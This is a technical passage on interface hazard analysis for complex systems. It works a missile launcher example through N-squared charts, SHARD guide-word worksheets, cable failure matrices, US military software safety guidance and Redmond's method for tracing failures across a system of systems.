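A hub is an element with many filled cells in its row and column. The computer is the hub of the air-defense system, with three filled cells in its row and four in its column. All seven flows of data and commands begin or end at the computer. One of Lano's figures, which NASA reproduced, marks as critical a function that exchanges inputs and outputs with all the others in its group.

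A hub is a good place to start the hazard analysis because a single fault there can corrupt several flows at once. If the computer's clock is wrong, for instance, the computer could mispredict the aircraft's position and put the wrong time stamp on the fire command. The hub also makes safeguards weaker than they appear. The operator's display and the fire command both come from the computer, so an error in its tracks could mislead the operator into approving the wrong shot.

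The power unit is a single point of dependence. Its row is full, so all four other elements need it. Its column is empty, so no element can signal it to shed load or protect the launcher's supply first. Its row contains no data, so it sends no warning of a coming failure, and the computer detects the failure only when it loses power.

A feedback loop appears as two filled cells in mirror positions across the diagonal. The computer has separate loops with the radar, the console and the launcher. For each loop, an analyst can ask what happens when one half is late or wrong. The computer cues the radar from the tracks it already has, so a bad track could point the radar at the wrong patch of sky, where it would not make the measurement that would correct the error. In the console's loop, the operator consents to the target on the screen. If the computer switches targets before the consent arrives,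 it might apply the consent to the new target.

A command without a filled cell in the mirror position has no direct feedback, so the sender may not find out whether the receiver obeyed. Every command in the example has a filled mirror cell, but that is weak evidence of safety. The launcher's status message does not show which fire command the launcher last accepted. The analyst has to read the record for the return flow to see whether it shows that the receiver obeyed the command.

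Loops through three or more elements are harder to see because their cells are not in mirror positions. Reordering the elements on the diagonal can bring the members of a loop together in one block without changing the flows.

### Choosing what goes on the diagonal

The number of cells grows roughly with the square of the number of elements.

| Elements | Off-diagonal cells | Time to review at two minutes a cell |
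|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 40 minutes |
| 20 | 380 | About 13 hours |
| 100 | 9,900 | 330 hours |

Few programs would spend 330 hours on a first pass, most of it on blank cells. Engineers can instead chart the system in levels. If they sort the 100 elements into ten groups of ten, they need one chart of the groups and one of the elements within each group. These eleven charts have 90 cells each, or 990 in total. But each cell on the chart of groups stands for 100 one-way connections between individual elements, so a single entry such as "data" could hide a dangerous flow among many harmless ones.

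Merging functions in an N-squared chart can hide interfaces, as in one of Lano's own examples, which Simpson and Simpson analyze. The original chart has nine functions, with 21 of its 72 off-diagonal cells filled. It contains two sets of three functions in which every function sends something to both of the others. Merging each set into a single function left a chart of five functions with seven filled cells. Simpson and Simpson's measure of disorder fell from 261 to 34, and they report that the simpler chart was a more effective design tool. But twelve of the original 21 filled cells were inside the merged sets and do not appear in the new chart, so a safety analyst who received only that chart could not examine those flows.

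Dividing an element further makes sense only when it contributes to a safety-critical function. In the air-defense system, the launcher could become a control board, a firing circuit and a loading-door sensor. The chart would grow from five elements to seven and from 20 cells to 42. The analyst could then see whether the sensor sends its signal to the firing circuit or only to the control board, which might ignore the signal because of a software fault.

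The chart also needs to show external systems. Vitech, a systems engineering software company, has extended its version to show external inputs and outputs, as its help page *N2 Diagram* explains. Engineers can add a row and column for them at the edge of the chart, which takes less space, or put each external system on the diagonal, which also provides cells for flows between two external systems. If another unit's radar and its command post both send tracks to the computer, the analyst needs to know whether the command post is repeating the radar's tracks. Otherwise the computer could count one measurement as two independent ones. A chart can also have whole systems on its diagonal, and one for a missile defense architecture of 11 systems would have 110 cells off the diagonal.

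People belong on the diagonal when they can cause a mishap or be hurt in one. The soldiers who reload the launcher do not appear in any ICD, but adding them as a sixth element raises the number of cells to 30 and reveals two missing interfaces. The crew cannot tell the computer that crew members are standing in front of the launcher, and no element warns the crew before the launcher moves. Listing the operator separately from the console would likewise give a misread screen its own cell.

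One chart may not cover every operating mode. Wheatcraft points out that a system's interfaces differ between stages of its life, such as testing, transport and maintenance, and that projects often discover a neglected interface only when they cannot connect their test equipment. Separate charts for engagement, reloading and maintenance would show these differences.

During an engagement, the cell from the computer to the launcher contains the arm and fire commands. During reloading, it should be blank. Since the cable is still there, the blank cell is accurate only if something blocks the commands. A software rule in the computer would block them as long as the computer worked properly. A switch at the launcher that the loading crew can lock would protect the crew even if the computer were faulty.

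The cells that differ between modes deserve particular attention because those interfaces can be affected when two elements are in different modes. If the computer has returned to engagement mode while the launcher is still reloading, it may send a command that the reloading chart rules out.

### When to use another diagram

Other diagrams show things that the chart hides.

| Diagram | Shows well | Tends to hide | When to prefer it |
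|---|---|---|---|
| N-squared chart | Every possible connection, including absent ones | Order of events, shared cables, who has authority | Checking a list of flows for gaps |
| Block diagram | The layout of the system and its physical routes | Connections that nobody thought to draw | Explaining the system, or finding shared equipment |
| Functional flow block diagram | The order in which functions happen | How long each function takes, and which equipment performs it | Finding steps that could happen out of sequence |
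| Design structure matrix | Groups and dependencies among many elements | What the flows contain | Sorting a large system into manageable parts |
| Control structure diagram | Who controls what, and with what feedback | Power, and flows outside the control hierarchy | Finding commands that are unsafe although nothing has failed |

Block diagrams are the most familiar alternative. Vitech's *Physical N2 Diagram* says that N-squared charts lack the technical detail of block diagrams but are simple and clear. For example, the arm and fire commands would share a cell whether they traveled on the same cable or separate ones, so an analyst needs a wiring drawing to tell whether one damaged cable could affect both. Vitech's software helps by offering separate N-squared charts for physical and logical connections, but a cell still doesn't show the route a cable takes through the vehicle.

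Omissions are hard to spot in a block diagram because a missing line leaves no empty space. Wheatcraft starts with a block diagram of the parent system for the overall picture, then uses an N-squared chart to refine what the engineers know about its interfaces, and then makes more detailed block diagrams of each system's connections.

A design structure matrix has the same layout as an N-squared chart, but its cells usually contain only a mark for each connection or a number for its strength. Because the cells are simple, software can process the matrix. Simpson and Simpson describe an automated N-squared chart by the systems engineer Derek Hitchins that applies similar techniques to Lano's format. It uses evolutionary computation to evaluate a system's structure.

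The chart can also be used to count two-step routes between elements. Let *M* be a matrix with a 1 for each cell of the air-defense chart that contains a flow and a 0 everywhere else. Each entry of *M*² is then the number of these routes from one element to another. The entry for console to launcher is 0 in *M* and 1 in *M*², because the operator can affect the launcher by one route, through the computer. These routes are easy to see in a chart of five elements, but the calculation saves a great deal of work with a hundred. It counts a route through a harmless status message the same as one through a fire command, so the analyst still has to check what the flows carry.

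The control structure diagram comes from STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a hazard analysis method associated with Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It arranges the elements by authority. In the example, the operator would be at the top, the computer below, and the radar and launcher at the bottom, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The diagram makes it clear that the operator can control the launcher only through the computer, which the N-squared chart shows only as a blank cell. It also prompts the analyst to consider what information each controller has about the thing it controls, such as whether the computer's record of the launcher's state is out of date. The diagram usually omits power, so an analyst who used it alone could miss the voltage drop that restarts the computer and launcher together.

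The N-squared chart is the best of these to draw first for finding interface hazards, because the others depend on knowing which connections exist. A control structure diagram is a useful second choice for a system like this one, whose worst mishaps come from commands.

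## Deriving hazards from each flow

Once the list and the chart agree, the analyst takes the flows one at a time and works out how each could go wrong. An engineer who considers the fire command without prompting will probably think of failures he or she has met before. Guide words are standard prompts, such as "late" or "omission", that help the engineer think of others. Applying a guide word to a flow gives a deviation, which is a way the flow could depart from its intended behavior. The analyst then records what the deviation would do, what could cause it, what would detect it and what should control it.

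### From chemical plants to software

The method comes from the chemical industry, where the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the mid-1960s to assess and improve designs for new plants. A team of about six people, including designers, operators and at least one independent expert, goes through a drawing of the plant and applies seven guide words to each pipe: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than, and reverse. Applying "more" to pressure, for example, might lead the team to consider a pump that runs against a closed valve. HAZOP suits interfaces well because it begins with what flows between components, while most other safety methods begin with the ways components fail.

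Some of these guide words fit data poorly. A fire command has no pressure or temperature, and its reverse is hard to define. In his University of York doctoral thesis, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey (1999) developed a variant for software called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). He treats each transfer of information as a service that should deliver a particular value at a particular time. His final version has five guide words.

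| Guide word | Meaning | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The service never happens | All or part of a message is missing, once, several times in a row or at regular intervals |
| Commission | The service happens when it should not | An expected message repeats, or a message arrives that nothing called for |
| Early | The service happens too soon | Ahead of a deadline, or ahead of some other event |
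| Late | The service happens too late | Behind a deadline, or behind some other event |
| Value | The content is wrong | Depends on the application |

The guide words overlap. If a message arrives with one field empty, an analyst could call it a partial omission or a wrong value. Pumfrey accepts either classification as long as the analyst treats similar cases the same way. Many control computers work in fixed cycles, and a message that arrives one cycle late counts as an omission in the cycle that needed it and a commission in the cycle where it arrives.

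### Detectable and undetectable values

A receiver can detect some wrong values but not others. If the radar reports an aircraft moving at 90,000 meters per second, the computer can reject the track as impossible. But it will use a track that is two kilometers from the aircraft's true position, because that track looks like any other. Protection against this second error has to come from outside the message, for example from another sensor.

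Pumfrey's early version of SHARD had six guide words, with separate ones for detectable and undetectable wrong values. He took this distinction from earlier research on computer failures, because designers need to know which errors a receiver could catch. But engineers who tried it found the distinction hard to apply, because they weren't sure whether "detectable" meant that some check could in principle catch the error or that the proposed design contained one.

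A later trial showed that the distinction also applies to the other guide words. For example, a computer can detect a missing message if it expects one every second, but not if messages come at irregular times. Pumfrey therefore went back to a single guide word for value and gave detection its own column in the worksheet. The analyst records whether any check could detect the deviation, then which checks the design includes.

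### One guide word applied to one flow

Before applying guide words, the analyst checks whether the flow is safe when everything works as intended. The fire command in the air-defense example fails this check because the ICD allows the launcher to fire while the loading door is open.

With the guide word "late", the deviation is that the fire command takes longer than the 50 milliseconds the ICD allows for the link. The launcher might then fire at a point the aircraft has already left, or after the operator has withdrawn consent.

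Pumfrey finds causes by adapting a rule from fault tree analysis, which works backward from an unwanted event. Primary causes are failures of the flow itself, such as a faulty link or a coding error in the computer. Secondary causes are problems elsewhere that disturb the sender, such as a hardware failure or bad input data. Command causes arise when the sender could work correctly but receives the wrong instruction or runs at the wrong time. For example, a fire command could be late because the computer's operating system delayed the launch routine to run another task.

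The command includes a time stamp, so the launcher could detect the delay. But the ICD doesn't specify how old a command has to be before the launcher rejects it. The analyst would recommend an age limit, which then becomes a requirement in the IRS.

If a deviation has no plausible cause, the analyst records the lack of a cause as the reason for accepting the design. Pumfrey still recommends briefly examining the deviation's effects, in case somebody finds a cause later.

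He also recommends working backward from the system's outputs. In the example, the analyst would start with the fire and arm commands and then move to the flows that influence them, such as fire consent and track data. If an output has no hazardous deviations, flows that contribute only to it need little attention. For each flow, the analyst records the effect on the immediate receiver and leaves longer chains of effects to a later step.

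### The 55 prompts

Eleven flows and five guide words give 55 prompts, 20 of which concern the four power flows. The guide words need some interpretation when applied to power. Omission is a loss of power, and commission is power in a circuit that a technician believes is off. Early and late describe the order in which equipment starts. For value, HAZOP's "more" and "less" are reminders to consider both high and low voltage.

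A prompt can produce more than one deviation. In one of Pumfrey's trials, nine flows and six guide words gave 54 prompts, from which the analysts examined 73 deviations. At that rate, the air-defense system would have about 75 deviations.

The table below takes the fire command through all five guide words, with detectable and undetectable values on separate rows.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect at the launcher | Detection and protection | Result |
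|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No command arrives after consent | Broken link | Missile stays armed | Status still shows "armed" | Hazard, because no rule makes the missile safe again |
| Commission | Command arrives without consent | Software fault in the computer | Armed missile launches | None, because the command has no proof of consent | Hazard |
| Commission | Command repeats | Computer resends after losing a status message | Launcher may treat the repeat as a new order | Sequence number, if the repeat keeps the old one | Hazard |
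| Early | Command arrives before the arm command | Messages out of order | None, because the missile is not armed | The ICD requires an armed missile | No hazard |
| Early | Command arrives before the loading door closes | Computer does not know the door is open | Missile launches near the loading crew | None in the ICD | Hazard |
| Late | Command takes more than 50 milliseconds to arrive | Delay in the link | Missile launches toward the wrong place | Time stamp, but no age limit | Hazard |
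| Value, detectable | Checksum is wrong | Electrical noise | Launcher discards the command | Checksum | Becomes an omission |
| Value, undetectable | Valid command names the wrong missile | Software fault in the computer | Wrong missile launches if it is armed | None | Hazard |

We assume that the ICD specifies a code for each of the four launcher status states (safe, armed, empty and faulty) but no rate, latency or time stamp for the status.

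| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect at the computer | Detection and protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Messages stop | Broken link | Computer relies on the last state or repeats a command | None without a set rate | Hazard |
| Commission | Extra copy of a current message arrives | Link sends it twice | Computer stores the same state again | None needed | No hazard |
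| Early | Message arrives sooner than usual | Timer fault | Computer learns the state sooner | None needed | No hazard |
| Late | "Safe" arrives after the launcher has armed | Busy link | Computer treats an armed launcher as safe | None without a time stamp | Hazard |
| Value, detectable | Code matches none of the four states | Electrical noise | Computer can reject the message | Comparison with the list of codes | Becomes an omission |
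| Value, undetectable | Armed launcher reports "safe" | Stuck sensor | Computer treats an armed launcher as safe | None without a second sensor | Hazard |

The ten prompts for these two flows produced fourteen deviations. Nine are hazards, two become omissions and three have no effect. A check that rejects a bad message still leaves the receiver without the message it needed. Pumfrey notes that a component can very rarely stop a deviation completely.

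Some HAZOP teams used to record only the hazardous deviations. According to Pumfrey, most studies now record every deviation, with a reason for accepting each one that needs no action. A reviewer can then see which prompts the team considered, and an analyst can quickly find the rows that a design change affects. For example, if a software update made the launcher store an early fire command until the missile was armed, the harmless row in the first table would become a hazard.

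The analyst turns a row into a hazard by combining the deviation with the conditions that make it dangerous. The second row of the fire command's table becomes "the launcher fires an armed missile without the operator's consent". Pumfrey would first try to eliminate such a hazard, then make it less likely, then limit its effects, and would use alerts and warnings only as a last resort.

One change can sometimes control hazards in several rows. For example, the console could generate a single-use consent code that the computer passes to the launcher. The launcher would reject any command with a missing, invalid or already used code, which would control both commission hazards. The analyst would then need to apply the guide words to the code as well, because the crew would be unable to fire if it were lost.

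### When the interface record has gaps

Each guide word depends on particular fields of the interface record.

| Guide word | Fields needed | Question with no answer if they are open |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Rate, behavior on loss | How long can the flow stop before it counts as a failure, and what does the receiver do then? |
| Commission | Preconditions, ordering | Which commands should the receiver refuse? |
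| Early | Ordering, initial state | What has to happen before this flow? |
| Late | Latency | How old can the information be when it arrives? |
| Value | Content, units, range, accuracy, behavior on invalid data | Which values are wrong, and which of them can the receiver reject? |

A launcher status that takes three seconds to arrive may be dangerous, but nobody can call it late unless the two sides have agreed on a latency limit. If all eleven records lacked this limit, eleven of the 55 prompts would have no answer.

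The range and accuracy fields help identify different errors in a value. The computer can reject a bearing of 400 degrees because it is outside the range, but a bearing that is three degrees off is within the range, so the analyst needs the accuracy field to decide whether it is an error.

When a field in the ICD is open, the analyst should leave the worksheet entry open too and request the missing information. "Not applicable" is right only when the guide word has no meaning for the flow. For example, an interrupt signal tells a computer that something has happened but carries no data, so it cannot have a wrong value. An analyst who wrote "not applicable" against "late" because the ICD had no latency limit would hide a gap in the design.

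Pumfrey also has analysts record how the data are encoded, how much the delay can vary and which communication protocol the flow uses. The protocol can change the effect of a deviation. In a pool protocol, the receiver can read the most recent value at any time. If the radar stops sending tracks, the computer keeps working with the last one, so the omission becomes an undetected wrong value. In a channel protocol, the receiver waits for new data, so the same failure would stall the computer.

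### What happened when engineers tried SHARD

Pumfrey developed the method through four main case studies, and an engineer at British Aerospace Airbus carried out a separate trial.

| System | How the analysts worked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control on a frigate | Small informal group, never finished | About 70 entries, with many questions about an old and poorly documented design |
| Test and data system on an aircraft | Team of five for two days | Seven flows, and confirmation of a hazard missing from the earlier analysis |
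| Computer-assisted brakes | Two researchers for about 300 hours | 73 deviations on nine flows, much of the work repeated after design changes |
| Missile interlock on a frigate | Mostly company engineers | Weak points that matched the company's own concerns, and a recommendation to adopt SHARD |
| Partly completed Airbus design | Review after the design work | A problem that the project team had found only during rig testing |

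In the aircraft trial, the team using SHARD found every safety-related failure that earlier analysts had recorded for the same functions. Those analysts had used functional failure analysis, a simpler method that applies similar prompts to functions instead of flows. But some people worked on both analyses, so the agreement is weak evidence that a team using only SHARD would find as much.

The work can be slow. The brake study took 300 hours, or about 33 per flow. At that rate, the air-defense system would take some 370 hours. That estimate is probably too high for a stable design, because the brake study's hours included redesign and repeated analysis. After the aircraft trial, Pumfrey concluded that full team meetings suit only high-level analysis. Pairs did better on the details of the brakes than one person working alone, who tended to run out of ideas.

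The Airbus trial cost less than one twenty-fifth as much as the redevelopment that followed the late discovery of a single problem. Pumfrey warns that this one problem distorts the comparison. He thinks a more realistic estimate is that SHARD costs about as much as functional failure analysis.

None of these trials measured how many hazards SHARD misses. Pumfrey argues that a fair comparison between methods would be very hard to arrange, because accidents are rare, analysts differ in ability, and analysts who used both methods would carry ideas from one to the other. At the time of the thesis, no company had used SHARD on a live project. The trials are reasonable evidence that engineers can use SHARD to find real problems, but they do not show that it finds more than other methods.

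### Shorts and breaks in cables

Analysts apply guide words to one flow at a time, but a damaged cable can connect two flows that should be separate. The US Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Organization developed the cable failure matrix for this problem. Its *Methodology for System Safety Analysis* (SAMSO STD 68-8B), which probably dates from August 1977 and replaced a May 1974 edition, requires contractors to prepare a matrix for each cable assembly.

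The analyst first lists every wire with its function, route, type and both end connections, and adds its worst-case voltage and current from the latest interface control drawings. The analyst then considers three kinds of fault in the bundle: a short between two wires, a short between a wire and the shield (the metal layer that keeps out interference), and a broken wire (an "open wire" in the standard).

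The standard's simplest example is a cable with seven wires and a seven-pin connector at each end. Any wire can short to any of the other six, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice:

7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 wire pairs

The bundle also has seven possible shorts to the shield and seven possible open wires, for a total of 35 single faults. A bundle of 20 wires would have 230. The Space and Missile Systems Organization lets the analyst leave out pairs of wires that never run together, as can happen in a branched cable.

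The connectors need a separate matrix because a bent pin can short to another pin or the metal case. The analyst includes only the shorts that the geometry allows, and treats pins of size 8 gauge or larger as too stiff to bend onto another pin, although a thinner pin can still bend onto them. Two identical connectors can share one matrix.

Suppose a seven-wire cable inside the launcher connects the control board to the firing circuit. One wire supplies the loading-door sensor at up to 32 volts, and another carries the firing current. If the igniter needs only 10 volts, a short between these two wires could launch a missile without any command. The checksum and sequence number would not prevent this, because the fault occurs after the launcher has checked them. If the sensor's supply could never exceed 5 volts, the same short would probably not fire the missile. The analyst therefore needs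 worst-case values from the ICD, since normal operating values could be misleading.

Under the same guide words, this short is a commission and a break in the firing wire is an omission. But an analyst who applied them only to the firing current might never think of the door sensor as a cause.

### Effects that cross a system boundary

The same standard has a worksheet for software, which the Space and Missile Systems Organization calls a software hazardous effects analysis. For each software function, the analyst describes its purpose, the hazard it could cause, the hazard's category, the effect on safety and any recommended requirements. The analyst treats the software and its computer as one unit and considers every legal path through the program. The analyst must also consider restarts during critical routines and one illegal skip, a jump to the wrong place in the program that could happen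 at any moment.

The contractor who writes the software may be unable to rate a hazard whose effect depends on equipment that another company builds. For example, the computer's maker might find that a restart repeats the fire command but not know how the launcher would respond.

In that case, the analyst enters a "marginal flag" in place of the hazard category. The flag alerts the contractor responsible for the combined safety analysis, who then examines the interface. Hardware analysts also use it for a hazard that appears only when their equipment becomes part of the larger system and could then cause death, major injury or major damage. The name can be misleading because "Marginal" is also a low severity category in MIL-STD-882E. In the 1970s worksheet, the flag means that the hazard might be severe and still needs a rating. If the analyst entered a low category instead, other contractors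 could easily ignore the hazard.

### Interfaces in US joint software guidance

More recent US guidance organizes the work around functions. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) has analysts list every function a system performs and apply Task 208's prompts (loss, malfunction, wrong sequence and wrong time) to each one.

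These four prompts cover most of what SHARD covers. The clearest difference is commission, because none of the four directly describes a function that operates without being called for. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities deal with this partly by advising analysts to keep a list of undesired functions and make sure the system either cannot perform them or has interlocks to prevent them. A program that uses only the four prompts could miss a spurious fire command, so adding "commission" as a fifth would be a sensible precaution.

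When analysts look for causes in the preliminary hazard analysis, they have to consider hardware, software and human causes together so that they include the functional and physical interfaces between them. As the design matures, they examine the software's interfaces with hardware, operators and other software modules. They must also account for contractual interfaces between the system integrator and its suppliers. The guide does not require a separate worksheet for each flow, but a list of flows and their deviations would supply much of the information these analyses need.

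The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities use "Issue Fire Command" as an example of a requirement that contributes to risk. Analysts tag it as safety-significant and then trace it to lower-level requirements that control the hazards. For the air-defense system, those could include the age limit, the consent code and a closed loading door.

According to the guide, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities do not assign software a probability of failure. They recommend that analysts who use a fault tree to calculate the probability of a mishap set the software's failure probability to one, to show how much the design depends on the software. An analyst who follows this advice cannot dismiss a spurious fire command by arguing that the software is reliable, and has to point to something outside the software, such as the switch that the loading crew can lock.

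## Tracing a failure through several systems to a mishap

The worksheet for a single flow ends with the effect on the element that receives it, but some failures do no harm there and become dangerous only two or three elements later. Suppose a sensor in the launcher sticks, so the launcher reports "safe" while a missile is armed. The computer passes the status to the console, which displays it, and the operator tells a maintainer that it is safe to approach. The maintainer then stands in front of an armed missile, where a stray fire command would be fatal.

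No single interface shows this hazard. The status message has a valid code, the display data match the status the computer received, and the operator reads the screen correctly. An analyst who examined only the interface between the launcher and the computer would see that the computer could hold a false status, but not that a maintainer's life might depend on it. Someone looking only at the display would know that people rely on it, but would have no particular reason to doubt the launcher's sensor.

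*A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, sets out a way to find such chains. Redmond developed it for systems of systems, but the same steps work for the elements of one system. One of his examples is the accident in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. By his account, an airborne warning aircraft had identified the helicopters as friendly, but the fighters received them as unidentified. The accident had other causes, but this error became fatal only after it crossed from one system to another.

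### A model of each system

The analyst first lists the systems and makes a table of which ones can connect. The table includes every possible connection, even those that weather or distance would often prevent. Each cell records whether the connection is one to one, one to many, many to one or many to many. For example, a one-to-many connection might link one command center to the many launchers it directs.

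Next, the analyst sets a common vocabulary in which every input and output has a three-part name: the transmission path (such as a network or a voice channel), the message type (command, data or response) and the message name. The analyst also chooses the guide words.

Each system then needs what Redmond calls an input/output/mishap model, which treats the system as a black box and records only how failures enter it, leave it or cause harm in it. The analyst applies each guide word to each input and asks whether that failure could cause a mishap in the system or make one of its outputs fail. The analyst then does the same for each output, asking whether a fault inside the system could cause that failure.

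The lists of mishaps can come from earlier safety work on the individual systems. Redmond argues that connecting systems adds no new source of energy, so it creates no new mishaps, only new ways for the old ones to happen. For example, a destroyer could always fire a missile at the wrong target, but once it takes target data from an observation aircraft, an error in the aircraft can cause the same mishap. Reusing the earlier lists saves a good deal of work, but they must be complete. If a launcher's makers had only tested it on an empty range, they might not have listed a hit on a friendly aircraft.

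The models for the launcher example would include the entries below. The maintainer is a separate element here, and the operator's spoken all-clear is a flow that was not in the original list of eleven. Redmond requires analysts to include voice channels because people can use them to bypass a system's checks.

| Element | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Sensor sticks | Status output is "safe" while a missile is armed |
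| Computer | Status input is falsely "safe" | Display output is falsely "safe" |
| Console and operator | Display input is falsely "safe" | Operator gives a false all-clear |
| Maintainer | All-clear is false, and the launcher fires | Mishap: the launch kills the maintainer |

The computer's team can write its row without knowing whether the launcher could send a false status. Each model is self-contained, so a change to one system usually requires changing only that system's model.

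### Searching backward from the mishap

The search works backward from the mishap through the outputs that could cause it. The maintainer's row shows that the mishap requires a false all-clear, which the operator can give. The operator's row shows that this requires a false display from the computer, and the computer's row shows that the false display requires a false status from the launcher. This branch ends at the stuck sensor because that fault begins inside a system. A second branch traces why the launcher fired, which might be because of a software fault in the computer. The result resembles a fault tree, and software can build it by matching failed outputs to failed inputs wherever the table allows a connection.

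The matching works only if both sides use the same names. In Redmond's example, one team calls a message "Target Location" and another calls it "Location of Target". A program that compares the text finds no match and stops, so the hazard never appears in the results. The analyst gets no error message, and the missing hazard looks the same as a safe connection.

Redmond's thesis contains such a slip, calling a radar input "Network Data Cue" when explaining how to analyze the radar's inputs but "Network Command Cue" in the data tables. His software avoided the problem by having users choose names from lists. Another solution is to match flows by interface record number and print every input and output that has no partner, so that someone can check whether the gap is real.

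Guide words can cause the same trouble. Redmond's list has both "None", for a result that does not happen, and "Omission", for an output that is missing. If the sender's team files a lost message under one and the receiver's team files it under the other, the search will not connect the two entries. All the teams therefore have to be consistent with one another, as Pumfrey asks a single analyst to be.

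The same name can also mean different things, as "bearing" did for the two teams, so the analyst still has to compare the records' content fields.

### Combining the probabilities

The consequence of a chain is the severity of the mishap at its end. To estimate the probability, the analyst rates each event in the chain on the five levels of MIL-STD-882D, the edition of the safety standard then in force. Over the life of an item, they are:

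- Frequent: above 1 in 10
- Probable: 1 in 10 to 1 in 100
- Occasional: 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000
- Remote: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million
- Improbable: below 1 in a million

The rating for a link is the probability that it passes the failure on, given that the failure has reached it. A link that always does so is therefore Frequent. Since every event in the chain has to happen, the analyst combines the ratings two at a time with a table. In Redmond's example table, Frequent leaves the other rating unchanged, and Improbable combined with anything gives Improbable. The remaining pairs give these results:

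| Pair of ratings | Combined rating |
|---|---|
| Probable and Probable | Occasional |
| Probable and Occasional | Remote |
| Probable and Remote | Remote |
| Occasional and Occasional | Remote |
| Occasional and Remote | Improbable |
| Remote and Remote | Improbable |

Redmond works through a chain with the ratings Remote, Frequent, Occasional and Frequent. In the launcher example, these could stand for the following events:

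1. The sensor sticks (Remote).
2. The computer and the operator pass on the false status (Frequent).
3. The computer sends a spurious fire command (Occasional).
4. The launch kills the maintainer (Frequent).

Remote and Frequent give Remote. Adding Occasional gives Improbable, and the final Frequent leaves it there.

This result depends on how the analyst reads the ranges. The table uses a middle value for each level, halfway between the limits on a logarithmic scale:

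10^−4.5 × 10^−0.5 × 10^−2.5 × 10^−0.5 = 10^−8

That is well below one in a million. With the upper limit of each range, the result is a thousand times larger:

10^−3 × 1 × 10^−2 × 1 = 10^−5

This is Remote. Redmond gives four tables, from optimistic to conservative, and recommends a more conservative one where safety matters more. The table based on upper limits seems the better choice for a chain that ends in a death.

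With this table, the order in which the analyst combines the ratings can change the result, although Redmond assumes it does not. Suppose there are two Occasional events and one Probable event. Combining the two Occasional events gives Remote, and adding the Probable event leaves it at Remote. Combining one Occasional event with the Probable event also gives Remote, but adding the other Occasional event then gives Improbable. The results differ because of rounding, as each step replaces a range of numbers with a single label. An analyst can avoid this by multiplying numerical estimates and assigning a label only at the end.

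Multiplying probabilities can also understate the risk when events share a cause. If one voltage drop both corrupts the launcher's status and makes the computer send a fire command, the two failures will tend to happen together. The probability of the chain could then be close to that of the voltage drop alone.

### The missile defense case

Redmond tried the technique on the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, a network of sensors, weapons and command centers. His version had 11 types of system, including Aegis destroyers, Patriot missiles and an airborne laser. He defined seven message names, such as "Fire" and "Target Track", and 13 guide words.

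Redmond's table of connections fills 62 of the 110 cells off the diagonal. Each connection appears twice, once from each side, so there are 31 connected pairs. An N-squared chart would show the direction of each flow, but with this table a reader has to find it in the lists of inputs and outputs. However, the table's diagonal cells can record a connection between two destroyers, which an N-squared chart can record only if each destroyer has its own row.

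He spent two months writing a program of about 5,500 lines to do the search, and it found 364 interface hazards. His data tables account for all of them. In 87, the failure passes directly from one system to another, as when a destroyer classifies a friendly aircraft as a threat and a Patriot battery fires at it. In the other 277, the failure passes through the command center. The total seems to leave out eight hazards in which a failure passes between two destroyers or two forward-based radars, although the connection table allows them.

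Many of the 364 chains are very similar. They end in only 41 different pairings of a failed input with a mishap, and Redmond recommends grouping them so that common types don't crowd out the rest. Grouping also helps in judging risk. Eight of the chains end with a Patriot missile hitting a friendly system, and whoever decides whether that risk is acceptable needs the total probability across all eight. Redmond considers this kind of misidentification the most significant hazard in the case, and notes that Patriot had already confused low-flying aircraft with cruise missiles several times.

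To test how the technique handles change, he added an imaginary sensor that detects missile launches. Its model had one failure, a false detection. The program found 18 more hazards without changes to any other system's model. After a false detection, the command center could wrongly cue a radar, wrongly send a weapon an order to fire over the network, or wrongly give that order by voice. Each of these three errors could cause harm in six ways.

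This is good evidence that analysts can reuse the models, although the test was easy because the new sensor sent a type of message that the command center's model already covered. If the sensor had sent a new type, such as a warning about decoys, someone would have had to extend that model before the search could find anything.

The case is weaker evidence that the technique finds a real system's hazards. Redmond based the data on each system's general role and warned that they might not match its actual performance. The program searched only for some basic patterns of hazard, and he had no list of known hazards to compare with the results, so the number 364 does not show how many the search missed. He argues that the simplified data do not affect the validity of the case. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that software can assemble the chains, as his was, but not if the claim is that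 it assembles the important ones.

The recorded failures also use only two of the 13 guide words, Commission and Subtle Incorrect (a wrong value that the receiver cannot detect). As a result, none of the 364 hazards involves a late or missing message, even though a late track could easily send an interceptor to the wrong place. The search would also miss the launcher example, because although the interceptors in the case send status messages, their models contain no false status, and the command center's model does not link a false status to anything else.

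One of the published results also depends on the order in which the analyst combines the ratings. In this chain, a false detection by the airborne laser leads the command center to cue a sea-based radar, whose beam harms someone nearby. The three events are rated Remote, Probable and Occasional, and the thesis rates the whole chain Remote. Redmond's most conservative table gives Remote if the analyst starts from the laser, but Improbable if the analyst starts from the radar.

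Redmond, Michael and Shebalin later presented the technique at an engineering conference, in *Interface hazard analysis for system of systems* (2008). The technique also contributed to wider work on software validation. *Hazard Analysis and Validation Metrics Framework for System of Systems Software Safety* (Michael, Shing and colleagues, 2010) proposed using hazard analysis, and the software requirements that come from it, to judge whether a system of systems is fit for its purpose.

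### Failures that combine

Some mishaps require two inputs to fail, like the false all-clear and the fire command. Redmond's models allow such links, though his case data contain none. He warns that it is hard to cover every combination of failures. For a system with ten inputs and ten guide words, there are 100 possible failures of a single input, but he counts 9,000 combinations for two inputs and 720,000 for three.

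These counts treat "A fails and B fails" as different from "B fails and A fails". His models do not record which failure came first, so each pair appears twice in his total and each set of three appears six times. The number of distinct combinations is smaller:

- Two inputs: 9,000 ÷ 2 = 4,500
- Three inputs: 720,000 ÷ 6 = 120,000

More generally, for *n* inputs and *g* guide words, *k* inputs can fail together in C(*n*, *k*) × *g*^*k* ways, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* inputs from *n*.

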